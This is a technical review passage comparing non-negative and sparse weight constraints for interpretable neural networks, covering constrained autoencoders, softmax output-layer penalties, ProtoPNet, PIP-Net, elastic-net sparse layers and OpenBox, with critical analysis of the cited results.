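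For autoencoders with 200 hidden units trained on NORB, the 2018 paper describes the L1/L2-NCSAE's receptive fields as showing the real edges of the toys. The NCAE's edges were fuzzy, and the other two autoencoders learned patterns that covered whole objects.

This comparison is the most direct evidence that the L1 term changes the weights, but Ayinde and Zurada trained each autoencoder on MNIST only once for it, so some of the difference could be due to the random starting weights. They also don't report what share of the weights was negative or close to zero, or Hoyer's measure, which Hosseini-Asl and colleagues had used for the NCAE.

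The images of the receptive fields can show that large negative weights are gone, but not whether small ones are. In these images, a weight of −1 is black, 0 is mid-grey and 1 is white, so a weight of −0.05 differs from zero by only 2.5% of the range from black to white, which is hard to see.

A natural control would be an NCAE with $\alpha = 0.006$, which applies the same penalty to weights between −0.1 and 0. If its weights looked like those of the L1/L2-NCSAE, the improvement would come from a stronger penalty rather than from combining L1 and L2 penalties. Neither the 2018 paper nor the dissertation includes this comparison.

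The penalty also treats each weight separately, so it does nothing to stop two units from learning the same pattern. Ayinde tested for this by grouping receptive fields whose average correlation was above a threshold and keeping one from each group. At a threshold of 0.5, 200 units trained on MNIST yielded 194 distinct receptive fields with the NCAE but 166 with the combined penalty. Over ten runs with the combined penalty, an average of 172 units remained after merging, and a classifier built on them was as accurate after fine-tuning as one built on all 200. Duplicates can help a reader because one explanation covers several units, but they also mean that a picture of 200 receptive fields may show fewer than 200 different parts.

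### Reconstruction

Ayinde and Zurada measured the reconstruction error on the MNIST training images for different numbers of hidden units. The L1/L2-NCSAE had a lower error than the SAE and the dropout autoencoder. Its error was also lower than the NCAE's in smaller networks, but slightly higher above 400 hidden units. A magnified part of the graph near 500 units shows this difference within a range of 1.9 to 2.3, on an axis that runs to 12.

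The paper presents the L1/L2-NCSAE's lower reconstruction error as expected, but adding a penalty gives no reason to expect it. The network's hidden activities were also closer to the sparsity target at every size tested. The NCAE's loss is the sum of the reconstruction error, the activation sparsity term and the L2 penalty on negative weights. If the NCAE had reached the minimum of this loss, another network could do better on the first two terms only if the sum of its squared negative weights were larger. The histograms suggest that the L1/L2-NCSAE's sum was smaller.

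The most likely explanation is that the NCAE had not reached its lowest loss. Training may have stopped too early or settled on a poorer solution. The extra term might have helped the optimiser find a better one, or a different random start might have reversed the ranking. In that case, only the lower error in smaller networks needs explaining, since a stronger penalty would be expected to raise the error, as it did above 400 units.

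Ayinde's dissertation reports that in experiments with the NCAE, the remaining negative weights were essential for good reconstruction and classification, which fits the result for large networks. If so, removing them should worsen performance, as it did in the NNSAE.

### Accuracy

Ayinde and Zurada tested classification by stacking two autoencoders and a softmax layer, as Hosseini-Asl and colleagues had done. The hidden layers had 196 and 20 units for MNIST and 200 and 20 for NORB. Ayinde and Zurada added one new baseline, the adversarial autoencoder, which trains a second network to make the codes follow a chosen probability distribution. The table shows test accuracy in percent before and after fine-tuning, averaged over ten runs, and the number of fine-tuning epochs (passes through the training data).

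| Autoencoder | MNIST | Epochs | NORB | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1/L2-NCSAE | 84.7 → 97.4 | 84 | 69.5 → 81.2 | 196 |
| NCAE | 84.4 → 97.4 | 126 | 69.6 → 81.7 | 305 |
| SAE | 73.5 → 97.7 | 400 | 56.2 → 81.4 | 400 |
| NNSAE | 70.2 → 97.0 | 400 | 20.8 → 73.8 | 400 |
| Denoising | 55.1 → 97.2 | 400 | 46.1 → 80.7 | 400 |
| Dropout | 17.2 → 96.4 | 400 | 49.1 → 81.5 | 400 |
| Adversarial | 91.2 (final) | 1000 | 79.1 (final) | 1000 |

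The L1 term changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so the L1/L2-NCSAE and the NCAE are almost equally accurate throughout. The aim was to make the weights easier to read without losing accuracy, so this result is a success if the weights really are easier to read.

On MNIST, the SAE was the most accurate network after fine-tuning, with an error rate of 2.3% against 2.6% for both networks with one-sided penalties. In the 2016 experiments, the NCAE had outperformed the SAE by 0.62 points. The same research group therefore did not reproduce the advantage of penalising only negative weights in a second comparison. The NORB figures are lower than in 2016 for all the better networks, probably because Ayinde and Zurada used only one of NORB's two images of each toy, which halved the number of inputs.

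The paper contradicts itself about NORB. It says that the L1/L2-NCSAE and the NCAE do not differ significantly in accuracy after fine-tuning on either data set, but its table gives a p-value of 0.812 for MNIST and 0.001 for NORB. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good, and researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. By the table's figure, the NCAE's half-point lead on NORB is clearly significant. The paper also says later that the NCAE was slightly more accurate there.

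But the p-value doesn't seem to fit the other numbers in the table. On NORB, the NCAE's accuracy is 81.7% with a standard deviation of 0.95 points, and the L1/L2-NCSAE's is 81.2% with a standard deviation of 0.01 points. With ten runs each, an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of roughly 0.1, which would support the text. Similarly, the table gives a p-value below 0.001 for the SAE's lead on MNIST, while the means and standard deviations imply about 0.3. Ayinde and Zurada may have used a different test, or some of the printed numbers may be wrong. Either way, half-point differences in this table can't show which penalty is better.

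The clearest advantage of the L1/L2-NCSAE is faster fine-tuning. It needed about a third fewer epochs than the NCAE on both data sets, while the SAE, the NNSAE and the denoising and dropout autoencoders all ran for 400. Ayinde and Zurada also report that a network with non-negative weights classified the MNIST test images in 55 milliseconds, compared with 59.9 for an unconstrained one, and conclude that the constraint simplifies the network. This is weak evidence, because multiplying by a small or positive weight takes as long as multiplying by any other, unless the software skips zeros. In Ayinde's dissertation, the same type of network with the combined penalty took 62.1 milliseconds before fine-tuning and 56.3 afterwards, although its size had not changed.

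### A second comparison

The dissertation also repeats the MNIST experiment with 200 units in the first hidden layer instead of 196. It uses an $\alpha_1$ of 0.0001, which makes the L1 term a third as strong. Each cell gives accuracy in percent before and after fine-tuning.

| Autoencoder | 2018 paper | 2019 dissertation |
|---|---|---|
| L1/L2-NCSAE | 84.7 → 97.4 | 84.5 → 97.4 |
| NCAE | 84.4 → 97.4 | 84.9 → 97.5 |
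| SAE | 73.5 → 97.7 | 86.0 → 97.7 |

Cutting $\alpha_1$ to a third of its earlier value made no visible difference to the accuracy of the two networks with one-sided penalties, as one would expect if the L1 term has little influence on accuracy.

The SAE now scored 86.0% before fine-tuning, higher than the other two. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues had reported 52.8% for an SAE of the same size with the same nominal penalty settings. The large lead before fine-tuning, which disappeared when the SAE trained properly, was the main evidence that one-sided penalties produce better features for classification. Ayinde and Zurada attribute that lead to the network's ability to break data into parts.

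## Penalties on the output layer: which classes a feature speaks for

In a classifier's output layer, each hidden unit, usually called a feature, has one weight per class, and these weights determine which classes the unit is evidence for. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues penalised only this layer during fine-tuning, with a one-sided L2 penalty.

Penalties work differently here than in an autoencoder, because adding the same constant to all of a feature's softmax weights doesn't change any class probability. The penalty determines which of these equivalent sets of weights training reaches.

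### One feature under different penalties

Suppose that a feature has weights of (5, 1, 1, 1, −1) to five classes, so it favours the first class and counts against the last. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, ask which number $t$ one should subtract from all of a feature's weights to make a symmetric penalty as small as possible. Their penalty is the elastic net, a mixture of L1 and L2, so they minimise

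$$\sum_k \left[\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)(w_k - t)^2 + \alpha\,|w_k - t|\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of L1. They show that the best $t$ is the mean of the weights for L2 alone, the median for L1 alone, and a number between the two for any mixture.

| Penalty | Number subtracted | Resulting weights | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric L1 | 1 (the median) | (4, 0, 0, 0, −2) | 3 |
| Symmetric L2 | 1.4 (the mean) | (3.6, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −2.4) | 0 |
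| One-sided | −1 (the smallest weight) | (6, 2, 2, 2, 0) | 1 |

All three rows give the same probabilities. For this feature, an elastic net with $\alpha$ of at least 0.4 also subtracts exactly the median and produces three zeros. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it subtracts 1.25 and produces no zeros. Symmetric penalties also shrink the differences between the weights, but the table does not show this shrinkage.

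The one-sided penalty is zero for (6, 2, 2, 2, 0), and also for (7, 3, 3, 3, 1) and any larger upward shift. Since a shift can remove the whole penalty without changing the classification loss, the lowest total loss equals the lowest classification loss, however strong the penalty is. The penalty does not push the three weights of 2 towards zero, so it does not by itself make softmax weights sparse.

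Using L1 instead of L2 in the one-sided penalty doesn't change this. A true one-sided L1 term can hold an autoencoder weight at exactly zero when the rest of the loss pushes it weakly downward, but in a softmax layer all of the feature's weights can rise together instead.

### Why the constrained networks still had sparse output weights

Ayinde and Zurada nevertheless observed that most of the weights in their softmax layer became non-negative and sparse, although they give no figures for this layer. The free shift explains why few weights were negative. The sparsity probably comes from the features themselves.

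For one training example, the classification loss pushes the weight from feature $j$ to class $i$ with force

$$(y_i - p_i)\,h_j,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These forces add up to zero over the classes, so gradient descent on this loss alone never changes the sum of a feature's weights. If the weights start near zero, their mean stays near zero, as in the L2 row of the table. A one-sided penalty raises the sum until no weight is negative.

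If a feature is active only on images of one class, training raises its weight to that class and lowers its weights to the others. If the network confuses the class with the other four about equally often, those four weights fall by similar amounts, and the five weights end up at something like (4, −1, −1, −1, −1). The one-sided penalty turns these into (5, 0, 0, 0, 0), which is sparse.

But both sets of weights describe the same classifier, and adding 1 to the first set after training gives the second. An ordinary softmax layer may therefore look much denser than a constrained one without working any differently. A fair comparison would subtract each feature's median weight in both networks before counting zeros. The shifted weights are still easier to read, but getting them doesn't require a penalty.

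The small networks that Ayinde and Zurada used as illustrations also tend to make output layers look sparse. One of them distinguishes the digits 1, 2 and 6 with ten features. When the penalty raises each feature's lowest weight to about zero and no further, this alone leaves about a third of the weights near zero in a three-class layer, but only a tenth in a ten-class layer.

Their Reuters network had five features for ten topics, so some features had to contribute to several topics. The output for company earnings depended most on the fifth feature, less on the third and somewhat on the fourth. The output for acquisitions also depended mainly on the fifth and third, and somewhat on the second. A large weight from the fifth feature therefore doesn't identify either topic, and a reader has to compare all the weights to both topics to see how the network separates them.

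### Penalising links to other classes: ProtoPNet

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed an image classifier, ProtoPNet, around a readable last layer. Each of its features has a prototype, which is a small patch of a training image, and the feature's activity measures how closely any part of a new image resembles that patch. If $d$ is the smallest distance between the prototype and a patch of the new image, in terms of the network's internal activities, the similarity is

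$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon},$$

with a small constant $\epsilon$. It is large for a close match and near zero for a poor one. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the similarity was 6.5 to a prototype of that species' head and 4.4 to one of its wing. With weights of 1, the two would add 10.9 to the species' score.

Chen and colleagues gave every class ten prototypes of its own. The weight from a prototype starts at 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class, and these weights stay fixed while the earlier layers learn. A final stage then trains only the output weights, with an L1 penalty on links to other classes:

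$$J_{CL} + \lambda\sum_{k}\sum_{j \notin P_k} |w_{kj}|.$$

Here $J_{CL}$ is the classification loss and $P_k$ is the set of prototypes that belong to class $k$. The penalty applies to positive and negative weights alike, but not to the weight that connects a prototype to its own class. Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on "negative reasoning", in which it assigns a bird to one species because the bird does not look like another.

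This argument is weakened by the fact that adding the same constant to a prototype's weights for every class doesn't change the predictions. For example, weights of 1 to the prototype's own class and −0.5 to all others make the same predictions as weights of 1.5 and 0. The second set incurs no penalty, so training can remove the uniform negative weights without changing what the classifier predicts. A zero in the final layer therefore doesn't prove that the network has stopped reasoning by exclusion.

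The penalty discourages a prototype from affecting the other classes unequally. For example, a prototype of a red head might support a second red-headed species, or count against one lookalike. Both raise the penalty, although the first could be a sensible way to share a feature.

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on cropped photographs of 200 bird species, using each of six standard networks as its earlier layers. It was more accurate than the corresponding ordinary network in two cases and less accurate in four, by at most 3.5 percentage points. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but also tripled the number of prototypes to inspect. These comparisons cover the whole design, so they can't isolate the effect of the L1 penalty.

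One ProtoPNet for birds has 2,000 prototypes. According to *Beyond $L_2$* (2026), which studies explanations for such networks, traditional ProtoPNets have dense output layers in which every prototype slightly influences every class. Chen and colleagues aimed for weights of approximately zero, so this influence may come from many tiny weights. A reader can ignore one of them, but each class has 2,000 weights, one from every prototype, so the tiny ones could add up.

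### Few weights of either sign: the elastic net

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left a trained network's features unchanged and replaced only its output layer. They fitted the new layer with an elastic net, whose penalty is

$$\lambda\sum\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)w^2 + \alpha|w|\right].$$

The L2 part makes correlated features enter the model together, whereas the lasso tends to keep only one of them.

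They handled the penalty outside the gradient, as one could also have done in the 2018 autoencoder. After each gradient step on the classification loss, they replace every weight $w$ by

$$\frac{\text{sign}(w)\,\max(|w| - \lambda_1,\, 0)}{1+\lambda_2},$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the L1 and L2 strengths multiplied by the step size. If both are 0.1, a weight of 0.05 becomes exactly zero and a weight of 0.5 becomes about 0.36.

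Wong and colleagues fitted the layer at a sequence of penalty strengths rather than choosing one in advance. The first was just strong enough to keep every weight at zero, and each later fit started from the previous solution. This gives a curve of accuracy against sparsity, from which a user can choose a layer. In their tests, they took the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, an accurate layer could use just 20 to 30 of the 2,048 available features per class.

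They then checked how much of each layer's accuracy came from its largest weights. In the table, "top features" means the features with the largest weights, ten for the image tasks and five for the text tasks. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Task | Dense, all features | Dense, top features | Sparse, all features | Sparse, top features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 74.0 | 58.5 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
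| Ten types of scene | 83.3 | 83.6 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.5 | 53.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Insulting comments | 72.7 | 50.0 | 77.1 | 75.8 |

On the two text tasks, the dense layer did hardly better than guessing when it used only its five most heavily weighted features. For sentiment, it kept an accuracy of 91.3% without them, so an explanation based on its largest weights would describe features that barely affect its accuracy. In the sparse layers, the largest weights account for nearly all of the accuracy. Sparse layers lost the most accuracy on scenes, about six percentage points, but were more accurate than the dense layer on insults.

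Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could use the weights. In each of 1,000 tasks per layer, paid annotators saw pictures of five features that the layer used for some class, with their weights but without the name of the class. They then chose which of three photographs the network would match most strongly to that class. They were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense one, and guessing would give 33.3% for either.

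This is direct evidence that a sparse output layer helps people predict a network's behaviour, since both layers used the same features and the difference came from the weights. The elastic net allows weights of either sign, so the study doesn't show whether banning negative weights would help further.

Sparse layers also made errors easier to trace. For over 30% of the sparse ImageNet layer's mistakes, setting a single feature to zero corrected the prediction. When annotators saw a picture of that feature, they judged it present in the misclassified photograph about 70% of the time, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature.

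### Only positive evidence: PIP-Net

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, combine sparsity with a hard constraint against negative weights. For each small region of an image, their network divides a total activity of 1 among its prototypes. A prototype's presence score $p_d$ is its highest activity anywhere in the image. The score for class $k$ is then

$$s_k = \sum_d p_d\,w_{dk}, \qquad w_{dk} \geq 0.$$

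Nauta and colleagues compare this to a scoring sheet, on which each part found in the image adds points to some classes. Because there is no bias term, an image with no relevant parts scores near zero for every class, and the network can leave it unclassified.

During training, an ordinary softmax would keep unnecessary weights. In their example, scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1 become probabilities of 0.005, 0.983 and 0.012. The second class is already almost certain, so training gains little from lowering the other scores, and irrelevant prototypes can keep positive weights. Nauta and colleagues therefore replace each score by $\log(s_k^2+1)$ before applying the softmax. The exponential cancels the logarithm, which leaves

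$$P(k) = \frac{s_k^2+1}{\sum_j (s_j^2+1)}.$$

The same scores now give probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.11. If the second class is correct, lowering the first score from 1.2 to 0 reduces the loss by about 0.029, roughly eight times as much as with the ordinary softmax.

With an ordinary softmax, adding the same constant to every class's weight doesn't change the probabilities, so weights of (6, 2, 2, 2, 0) and (7, 3, 3, 3, 1) are equivalent. Nauta and colleagues' formula also removes this equivalence. With their formula, a fully present prototype gives the first class a probability of 0.70 with the first set and 0.61 with the second. A score of zero can mean that the network found no evidence only if the level of the weights matters in this way.

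However, the slope of $\log(s^2+1)$ approaches zero as the score does, much like the slope of an L2 penalty. The penalty may therefore leave small weights just above zero unless a training step pushes them to zero, where the non-negativity constraint stops them.

In practice, the output layers became very sparse. The table shows results, averaged over three runs, for the version of PIP-Net built on ConvNeXt, a standard image network. "Prototypes per image" counts the prototypes present in an image that have a non-zero weight to any class. The number for the predicted class is in brackets.

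| Data | Accuracy (%) | Prototypes in use | Prototypes per image | Zero weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 84.3 | 495 | 10 (4) | 99.3 |
| 196 car models | 88.2 | 515 | 9 (4) | 99.4 |
| 37 cat and dog breeds | 92.0 | 172 | 4 (2) | 99.4 |

With 768 possible prototypes, 200 bird species and 99.3% of the weights at zero, about 1,100 nonzero weights remain, or between five and six per species. Nauta and colleagues list ProtoPNet's accuracy as 79.2% on birds and 86.1% on cars, with about 2,000 prototypes for each data set. ProtoPool, which also lets classes share prototypes, was slightly more accurate than PIP-Net on both, at 85.5% and 88.9%. On a broader set of 158 object classes, PIP-Net reached 85% and an ordinary ConvNeXt reached 91%. These networks differ in many ways, so the figures don't show how much of any gap comes from forbidding negative weights.

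A short list of weights helps only if the reader can tell what each prototype stands for. To measure this on birds, Nauta and colleagues took the ten image patches that best matched each prototype and checked how often they showed the same body part. The average on test images was 93% for PIP-Net with ConvNeXt, 65% for PIP-Net with ResNet, an older network, and 46% for ProtoPNet with ResNet. Some of PIP-Net's consistency comes from its first training stage rather than from the output weights. That stage uses no class labels and requires two altered views of the same patch to activate the same prototype. After that stage alone, the ConvNeXt version scored 60%.

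The cat and dog classifier also worked well at declining pictures of other things. When Nauta and colleagues set its thresholds to accept 95% of cat and dog pictures, it wrongly accepted 0.9% of car pictures and 12.9% of bird pictures.

### Sparse non-negative layers since 2025

Recent prototype networks have kept PIP-Net's output layer and changed other parts. *PiPViT* (2025) applies it to retinal scans and generalises the training formula to $\log(s^n+1)$. It recommends values of $n$ above 2, which make training more sensitive to strongly present prototypes and less sensitive to weak ones. Higher values also bring back some of the overconfidence that Nauta and colleagues wanted to avoid. With $n = 4$, scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1 give the second class a probability of 0.987, slightly more than the ordinary softmax does.

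*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) builds its system, YoursProtoP, on PIP-Net and finds that users often encounter prototypes that lack a clear concept. With a sparse layer, users can see which prototypes support a class, but they still can't tell what the unclear ones represent.

*Beyond $L_2$* uses the zero weights to build explanations that provably account for a prediction. The prototypes with a non-zero weight to the predicted class determine its exact score, because every other prototype contributes nothing. Guaranteeing that no other class wins also requires upper limits on the other classes' scores. The activities in each region sum to 1, so a prototype with activity 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 for all the others there. When no weight is negative, these limits on activities directly give limits on scores. A dense layer with weights of both signs would require a much longer calculation.

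*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists L1 limits among several ways to constrain how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Another, common in networks with attention, requires the coefficients to be non-negative and sum to 1. Adding an L1 penalty to such coefficients can't make them sparser, because their absolute values always sum to 1 and the penalty is therefore constant.

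### The case for negative weights

The main argument for keeping negative weights is that the absence of a feature can be evidence. If two bird species look alike except for a red patch on one, a negative weight lets the patch count against the plain species, so a missing patch favours that species. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which classifies chest X-rays, describes PIP-Net's non-negative weights as a way to support reasoning from cases, in which prototypes only add evidence for a class.

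Evidence against a class matters because it can reveal faults, such as one Wong and colleagues found in Debiased-BERT, a language model that classifies comments as toxic or not. Its developers had trained it to stop treating mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. With a sparse output layer, the model no longer used such words as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the words associated with features that counted against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences changed the prediction to non-toxic in 74.4% of cases. It did the same in 62.2% of cases with the original dense model, but that model's output weights didn't make the fault apparent.

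A non-negative layer could also have revealed the fault if it had separate weights for "toxic" and "non-toxic". With two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so the same features would have had positive weights to "non-toxic". A reader who looked only at the weights to "toxic" would have missed these features.

With more classes, this shift can greatly increase an L1 penalty. If a feature lowers the score of one bird species by 2 relative to the other 199, the shift replaces a single weight of −2 with 199 weights of 2, and the penalty rises from 2λ to 398λ, where λ is its strength. Non-negativity and sparsity together therefore steer training towards features that support a few classes rather than features that rule out a few.

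Supporters of non-negative weights can reply that an image usually shows something else where a feature is missing. A bird without a red patch has plain feathers there, and a network can learn a prototype for those. The explanation then points to something a person can see in the photograph.

This doesn't work for every class. Nauta and colleagues describe a toy problem in which drawings with a sun or a dog belong to the first class and all other drawings belong to the second. They say an easily interpreted model should learn one prototype for the sun and one for the dog. But if PIP-Net has only those two prototypes, a drawing with neither a sun nor a dog scores zero for both classes, so the network can't choose the second class.

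A bias would solve the toy problem without negative weights. If the sun and the dog each add 2 to the first class and the second class has a bias of 1, every drawing gets the right label. The bird classifier could also use a bias for the plain species, but this would raise that species' score even for a photograph of a car, making it harder for the network to reject unfamiliar images.

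## Do constrained weights make a network easier to understand?

In Wong and colleagues' study, annotators predicted a classifier's behaviour better when its output layer was sparse, but the study didn't restrict the sign of the weights or change the hidden layers. For networks trained with a penalty on negative weights, including those in the hidden layers, most of the evidence is worked examples in which researchers follow an input through a small network and explain the result themselves.

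### Following a digit through the network

Ayinde and Zurada used their combined L1 and L2 penalty to train a network that distinguishes the digits 1, 2 and 6. The network has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of ten units each and three outputs. They then traced an image of a 2 through it.

In the first hidden layer, the fourth and seventh units were the most active, at 0.12 and 0.13. Ayinde and Zurada say that these two units respond to different parts of the digit and capture most of the information about it. In the second layer, the second, sixth, eighth and tenth units were the most active, at 0.091, 0.069, 0.061 and 0.061, which they attribute to strong connections with those two first-layer units. They also attribute the final answer to strong connections between these four units and the output for "2".

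A diagram in Ayinde and Zurada's overview of constrained autoencoders gives the remaining activations and the logits.

| Class | Logit | Lead of "2" over this class | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1" | 53.16 | 7.91 | 0.0004 |
| "2" | 61.07 | – | 0.9962 |
| "6" | 55.39 | 5.68 | 0.0034 |

The full list of activations makes the network look less selective. The other eight units in the first layer had activations between 0.016 and 0.082, which together made up 60% of the layer's activity. In the second layer, all ten activations were between 0.039 and 0.091, so every unit was slightly active.

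Strong connections to the output for "2" don't explain the answer either, because only the leads of 7.91 and 5.68 affect the probabilities. If $h_j$ is the activation of second-layer unit $j$, the lead over "1" is

$$v_2 - v_1 = \sum_j (w_{2j} - w_{1j})\,h_j + (b_2 - b_1) = 7.91.$$

The ten activations add up to only 0.547, so if the two biases are equal, "2" can lead "1" by 7.91 only if at least one unit's weight to "2" exceeds its weight to "1" by at least about 14.5. The differences may have to be much larger for the network to tell digits apart. For example, if another image lowered one unit's activation from 0.09 to 0.04 and changed nothing else, the drop could cancel that lead only if the unit's two weights differed by about 158.

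The published picture hides these sizes because it scales the weights to a range from −1 to 1. A logit of 61.07 requires an average output weight of about 112, unless a large bias supplies part of the logit. If the picture shows a weight of 112 as 1, a difference of 14.5 becomes 0.13, which a reader could easily overlook.

Biases matter in the hidden layers too, because only a negative bias can keep a unit with non-negative weights inactive. Some of Ayinde and Zurada's figures omit the biases.

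A more informative trace would list $(w_{2j} - w_{1j})h_j$ and $(w_{2j} - w_{6j})h_j$ for each second-layer unit. These twenty products and the bias differences add up to the two leads, so they would show whether the four named units determine the output. One could also set the fourth and seventh first-layer units to zero and see whether the network still outputs "2". Ayinde and Zurada report neither check.

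Their overview also has an example that is easier to verify. An NCAE with 196 hidden units and no sigmoid at its output reconstructs a 6 mainly from four units, with activations of 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. Each unit's decoder weights form a picture, and a reader can see that the four pictures add up to a 6. Reconstruction suits this kind of explanation because there are no competing classes to compare.

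### From words to topics

The Reuters network takes 200 words as input, passes them through hidden layers of ten and five units, and scores ten topics. For each first-layer unit, Ayinde and Zurada list the ten words with the largest weights. They then use the second-layer weights to see which word lists drive each of the five units, and the output weights to see which of those units drive each topic.

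Ayinde and Zurada trace the fifth second-layer unit back to word lists 1 and 4, and the third unit to list 3. The topics "earn" (company earnings) and "acq" (acquisitions) depend mainly on these two units, so they share their three main lists. Ayinde and Zurada distinguish the topics by list 6, which has some influence on "acq". These links help explain why the network assigns a story to one of these two topics rather than, say, grain, but they explain little about how it chooses between the two.

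The explanation also contradicts itself. Ayinde and Zurada first describe list 3 as one of the main triggers of "earn", through the third unit. In the next paragraph, they write that list 3 connects only to the fourth unit and is the least relevant list of all. Even the network's designers evidently misread its diagram, although the second layer has only five units.

Non-negative weights do make it easier to tell the direction of a word's effect on a topic's logit. A word can affect a topic along 50 routes, one for each combination of a first-layer and a second-layer unit. When weights can have either sign, a reader has to add up the routes to find that direction. If no weight is negative, the word can't lower the logit, although the topic's probability can still fall.

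Ayinde and Zurada say their diagram gives much better insight than the diagram of a network built from dropout autoencoders. They don't report asking anyone else to read the two diagrams.

### Explaining errors

A network's mistakes are a harder test for an explanation. Ayinde and Zurada trained another small network, with hidden layers of ten and five units, on NORB photographs of four-legged animals, human figures and airplanes. In the five test photographs they show from each class, the network classified all the human figures and four of the airplanes correctly, but it labelled two of the animals as airplanes, with probabilities of 0.57 and 0.60.

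They identify several units that respond mainly to human figures, and explain the two errors by saying that neither hidden layer captured enough features of these animals. This is plausible, but one could say it about almost any error after the fact. It doesn't explain why the network chose "airplane" rather than "human figure", or what change to the photograph would have corrected the answer.

The network also gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.57. The logit for "animal" may have been as little as 0.28 lower, so a small change in one bias could have reversed the result. It would be more convincing if someone could study the weights first and then predict which photographs the network would get wrong.

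### Counting linear pieces: OpenBox

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, introduced a method, OpenBox, that leaves no part of the calculation out. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive ReLU units, the whole network reduces to one linear classifier,

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \text{softmax}(\hat{\mathbf{W}}\mathbf{x} + \hat{\mathbf{b}}).$$

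OpenBox computes $\hat{\mathbf{W}}$ by multiplying the weights of the active units through the layers. All images that activate the same units share the same $\hat{\mathbf{W}}$, and each row is a picture of the weights for one class. The resulting predictions match the network's exactly.

Chu and colleagues used this to compare networks trained with and without Chorowski and Zurada's non-negativity and sparsity constraints. They used two pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing and accessories, with 4,000 training and 3,000 test images per class. Each network had two hidden layers, with eight and two units, and two outputs. The table shows the networks' test accuracy and how many of the 1,024 possible linear classifiers the training images activate.

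| | Ankle boots and bags | Coats and pullovers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without constraints | 99.9% | 86.8% |
| Accuracy with constraints | 99.9% | 86.7% |
| Linear classifiers without constraints | 78 | 23 |
| Linear classifiers with constraints | 3 | 18 |

This count doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a picture. The constraints reduced it greatly for boots and bags but only slightly for coats and pullovers. Even for coats and pullovers, one linear classifier covers 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, so a reader can understand most of the constrained network's behaviour from two pictures.

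This is probably because the constrained units rarely switch off. More ink can only raise a unit's input, so unless its bias is very negative, the unit stays on for nearly every image. The network then behaves almost like a linear model, which makes it easier to explain but means that the hidden layers add little.

Chu and colleagues report that the network outperformed logistic regression, a truly linear model, which reached 83.9% accuracy on coats and pullovers. But logistic regression classified only 84.7% of the training images correctly, while the constrained network's main linear classifier covers 98% of images and classified 89.4% of those correctly. Logistic regression could have represented that same classifier, so its training was probably far from optimal, and the network's real advantage may be smaller.

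In the same experiment, the constraints made a classifier with a single output less accurate. Constrained logistic regression reached only 69.8% accuracy on coats and pullovers, or 79.1% when Chu and colleagues swapped the labels. The constrained network, which has an output for each class, lost just 0.1 percentage points.

Chu and colleagues judged the pictures by eye. For coats and pullovers, they found that the unconstrained network's weights looked cluttered, while the constrained network's clearly highlighted the collar and breast of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover. They used these pictures to explain errors, such as a pullover with a white collar and breast that the network labelled as a coat. They always applied the two constraints together, so the comparison can't separate the effect of non-negativity from that of sparsity.

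Chu and colleagues also set the pixels with the largest weights to zero and measured how much the prediction changed. The prediction changed more when the pixels were chosen with OpenBox than with LIME, a popular method that approximates a model around a single input. This supports OpenBox, but they tested only constrained networks, so the result isn't evidence that the constraints helped.

### Weights as a list of conditions

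In *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, Pinto and Paquette (2025) pushed their network's weights towards 0 or 1. The network detects students who "game the system" by exploiting an algebra program's hints and feedback instead of working out the answers. Each example is a sequence of five actions, each described by yes-or-no features such as whether the student asked for help or entered an answer similar to the last one. The network slides 2,048 filters along the sequence, and each filter has weights for three consecutive actions.

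Pinto and Paquette added four penalties to the training loss. The first is

$$L_{bin} = \sum |w^2 - w|,$$

which is zero only if every weight is 0 or 1. For a negative weight, each term equals $w^2 + |w|$, which is a combined L2 and L1 penalty like Ayinde and Zurada's but without the smoothing. Between 0 and 1, the penalty pushes weights below 0.5 down to 0 and weights above 0.5 up to 1. It therefore clears away small positive weights, which a one-sided penalty ignores.

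The second penalty discourages too many positive weights in a single action, so that a reader has fewer features to consider. The third limits each action to one type of submission: a request for help, a correct answer or an incorrect one. The fourth discourages impossible combinations, such as a feature of help requests together with a feature of answers. Pinto and Paquette phased in the penalties one after another, with $L_{bin}$ last because the weights did not change easily if it came too early.

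The last layer has no learned weights. It flags a sequence if at least one filter finds every feature that the filter gives a weight of 1. For example, a filter might match a student who looks for the final hint, enters a wrong answer and then enters a similar wrong answer. The matching filter fully explains why the network flagged the student, because there are no biases or competing logits to account for.

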